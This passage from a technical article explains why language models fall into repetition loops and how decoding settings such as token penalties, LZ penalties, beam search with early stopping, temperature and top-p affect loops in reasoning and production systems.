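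The same penalties also apply to repeated tokens that are correct. A table with three columns may need four vertical bars per row. If each bar is a separate token with a probability of 0.98, a frequency penalty of 0.3 makes greedy decoding choose something else at the fourteenth bar, in the fourth row. Closing brackets and variable names in code have the same problem. Of these penalties, the repetition penalty harms quotation most. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, it also counts tokens in the prompt (*sampling params*), so the words of a passage that the user wants quoted are penalized before the model has written anything.

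### Penalties in long reasoning

Ginart and colleagues tested these penalties on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values, probably because reasoning thousands of tokens long repeats common words often. With a penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, QwQ repeated one token until the penalty on that token grew too large, then started repeating another.

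The repetition penalty worked better, but at its best settings up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures. Stronger penalties led to more loops, and at 1.5, QwQ looped in up to 90% of its answers to AIME problems. Ginart and colleagues warn that a strong penalty keeps the model from using tokens that have to recur often, such as spaces and full stops.

Ginart and colleagues' own method, the LZ penalty, borrows from file compression. It compares the last 32 tokens with the 512 before them and penalizes most heavily the tokens that would extend a long match. A token that last appeared further back carries no penalty. The method practically eliminated loops in both models without lowering their scores, even under greedy decoding, and slowed generation by at most about half a percent. They expect it to do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as the same letter 100 times.

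At the strength used, the LZ penalty can change the gap between two logits by at most about 2.7. That is too little to stop a loop token with probability 0.98 from being chosen under greedy decoding, so the penalty probably works there mainly by acting early, before self-reinforcement has made the loop nearly certain.

### Beam search and a presence penalty in production

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* tested two decoding changes on its system for explaining banking software. Under greedy decoding, 17 of 22 batch runs (77.3%) had repetition, and the average run took 92 minutes instead of the normal 28. The developers then tried beam search with and without early stopping, a setting that ends the search once it has enough finished outputs.

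| Candidates kept | Repetition with early stopping | Repetition without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 45% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 0% | 55% |

Beam search with five candidates and early stopping worked against all three kinds of loop, which occurred in business rules, function calls and diagrams. None of its 20 runs looped, although the true rate of looping could still be as high as 14%.

Early stopping probably matters so much because of how beam search scores candidates. Suppose an answer is complete, the end token has a probability of 0.02 and the loop token has 0.98. Ending lowers the log-probability by 3.9, while each further loop token lowers it by only 0.02. The looping candidate therefore scores higher than the finished one for about 190 more tokens, or almost 4,000 if the loop token's probability rises to 0.999. A search that continues to look for a better score can keep extending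 the loop for that long, whereas early stopping lets it return a finished answer.

Favouring finished answers can also cut good ones short. Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams produced shorter text, and with 64 or more candidates GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt. This probably did not happen in the banking system, because runs with early stopping took 27.8 minutes on average, close to the normal time. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* reports a separate measurement of 33.2 minutes for beam search with five candidates, which also needed five times as much memory for the model's record of earlier tokens.

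The presence penalty worked only for business rules. A value of 0.5 lowered the repetition rate from 13–30% to 8–15%, and at 1.2 none of 30 cases repeated. Compared with no penalty, human ratings of the output were 2% higher at 1.2 but 5% lower at 2.0.

A presence penalty of 1.2 changes the greedy choice only if the loop token is less than 3.3 times as likely as the best unused alternative. The looping business rules varied slightly, so the model may have had close alternatives at several points. It probably had fewer in the identical function calls. The diagrams posed a further difficulty because even a correct diagram must repeat the word "endif" many times.

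### What developers recommend

The usual advice for the reasoning models of early 2025 was to avoid low temperatures. Pipis and colleagues cite the official pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples, and Ginart and colleagues put the usual minimum at 0.5 to 0.7. The settings for Qwen's newer models add a presence penalty. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights* lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for general reasoning. For precise coding, it lists a temperature of 0.6 and a presence penalty of zero, as one would expect if penalties harm code.

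Without a penalty, a loop token with probability 0.98 exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so the decoder removes every alternative and the loop becomes permanent. If the decoder first applies a presence penalty of 1.5, and the alternatives have not yet appeared, the token's probability drops to 0.92. The alternatives then stay available, and the chance of remaining in the loop for twenty tokens falls from 100% to 17%. A loop token that starts above about 0.988 still exceeds the threshold after the penalty.

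The model-hosting company Doubleword quotes the Qwen team's warning that higher presence penalties can occasionally cause language mixing and slightly worse performance. The mixing may follow from the formula, because in a long answer most common words of one language have already appeared and carry the penalty, while their translations have not. Qwen used a presence penalty of 1.5 for published benchmark results of its 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, so those scores may not apply to the model without one.

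The advice can also be hard for users to follow. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that two sections of the page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave different settings for the same kind of task. One set the top-p threshold to 0.95 and the other to 1.0. If a loop token had a probability of 0.98, the first setting would discard all the alternatives and the second would keep them.

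The recommended settings do not always work, either. In the forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user who started with the recommended settings and tried many others reported that the model kept rewriting files and sometimes called the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times. A repetition penalty of 1.1 with a temperature of 0.4 seemed stable at first, but the repetition returned at about 30,000 tokens of context. This is one person's experience, but penalties on single tokens plausibly do little against a model that keeps returning to the same plan.

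High temperatures worsen a model's performance, but loops can hide this effect. After Liquid AI trained two models against loops, both scored better near greedy decoding than at a temperature of 1.0.

### What a decoding fix reveals about the cause

A loop that disappears at a higher temperature may still come from preference fine-tuning. Suppose an SFT model gives a loop token a probability of 0.80 and one alternative 0.20. DPO then doubles the gap between their logits, which raises the loop token to 0.94. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the model could leave the loop before DPO but cannot leave it afterwards. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the gap and restores the original probabilities, so the model can again leave the loop that DPO had made permanent.

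Self-reinforcement can make a loop token nearly certain even in a model that has only been pretrained, so a loop that persists at a high temperature does not point to preference fine-tuning as the cause.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* calls greedy decoding the root cause of its loops, partly because beam search removed them. But DPO nearly eliminated the same loops by changing the model. Welleck and colleagues kept greedy decoding and stopped GPT-2's endless outputs by changing how it computes the end token's probability. A loop needs a model that makes repetition likely and a decoder that keeps choosing it, so changing either can stop the loop, even if the other contributes more to it.

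Researchers can still use temperature to help identify why a model loops more after DPO. They could raise the DPO model's temperature until its predictions on ordinary text are, on average, as spread out as the SFT model's. If the extra loops disappear, a general sharpening of the probabilities is enough to explain them. If they remain, DPO probably changed something more specific, such as which token ranks first or how strongly the model continues a repeated passage.

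Both models would need to run without penalties, because penalties could hide a difference in how readily the two models loop. Hosting services may apply them automatically. Doubleword, for example, sets a default presence penalty of 1.5 for a large Qwen3.5 model.
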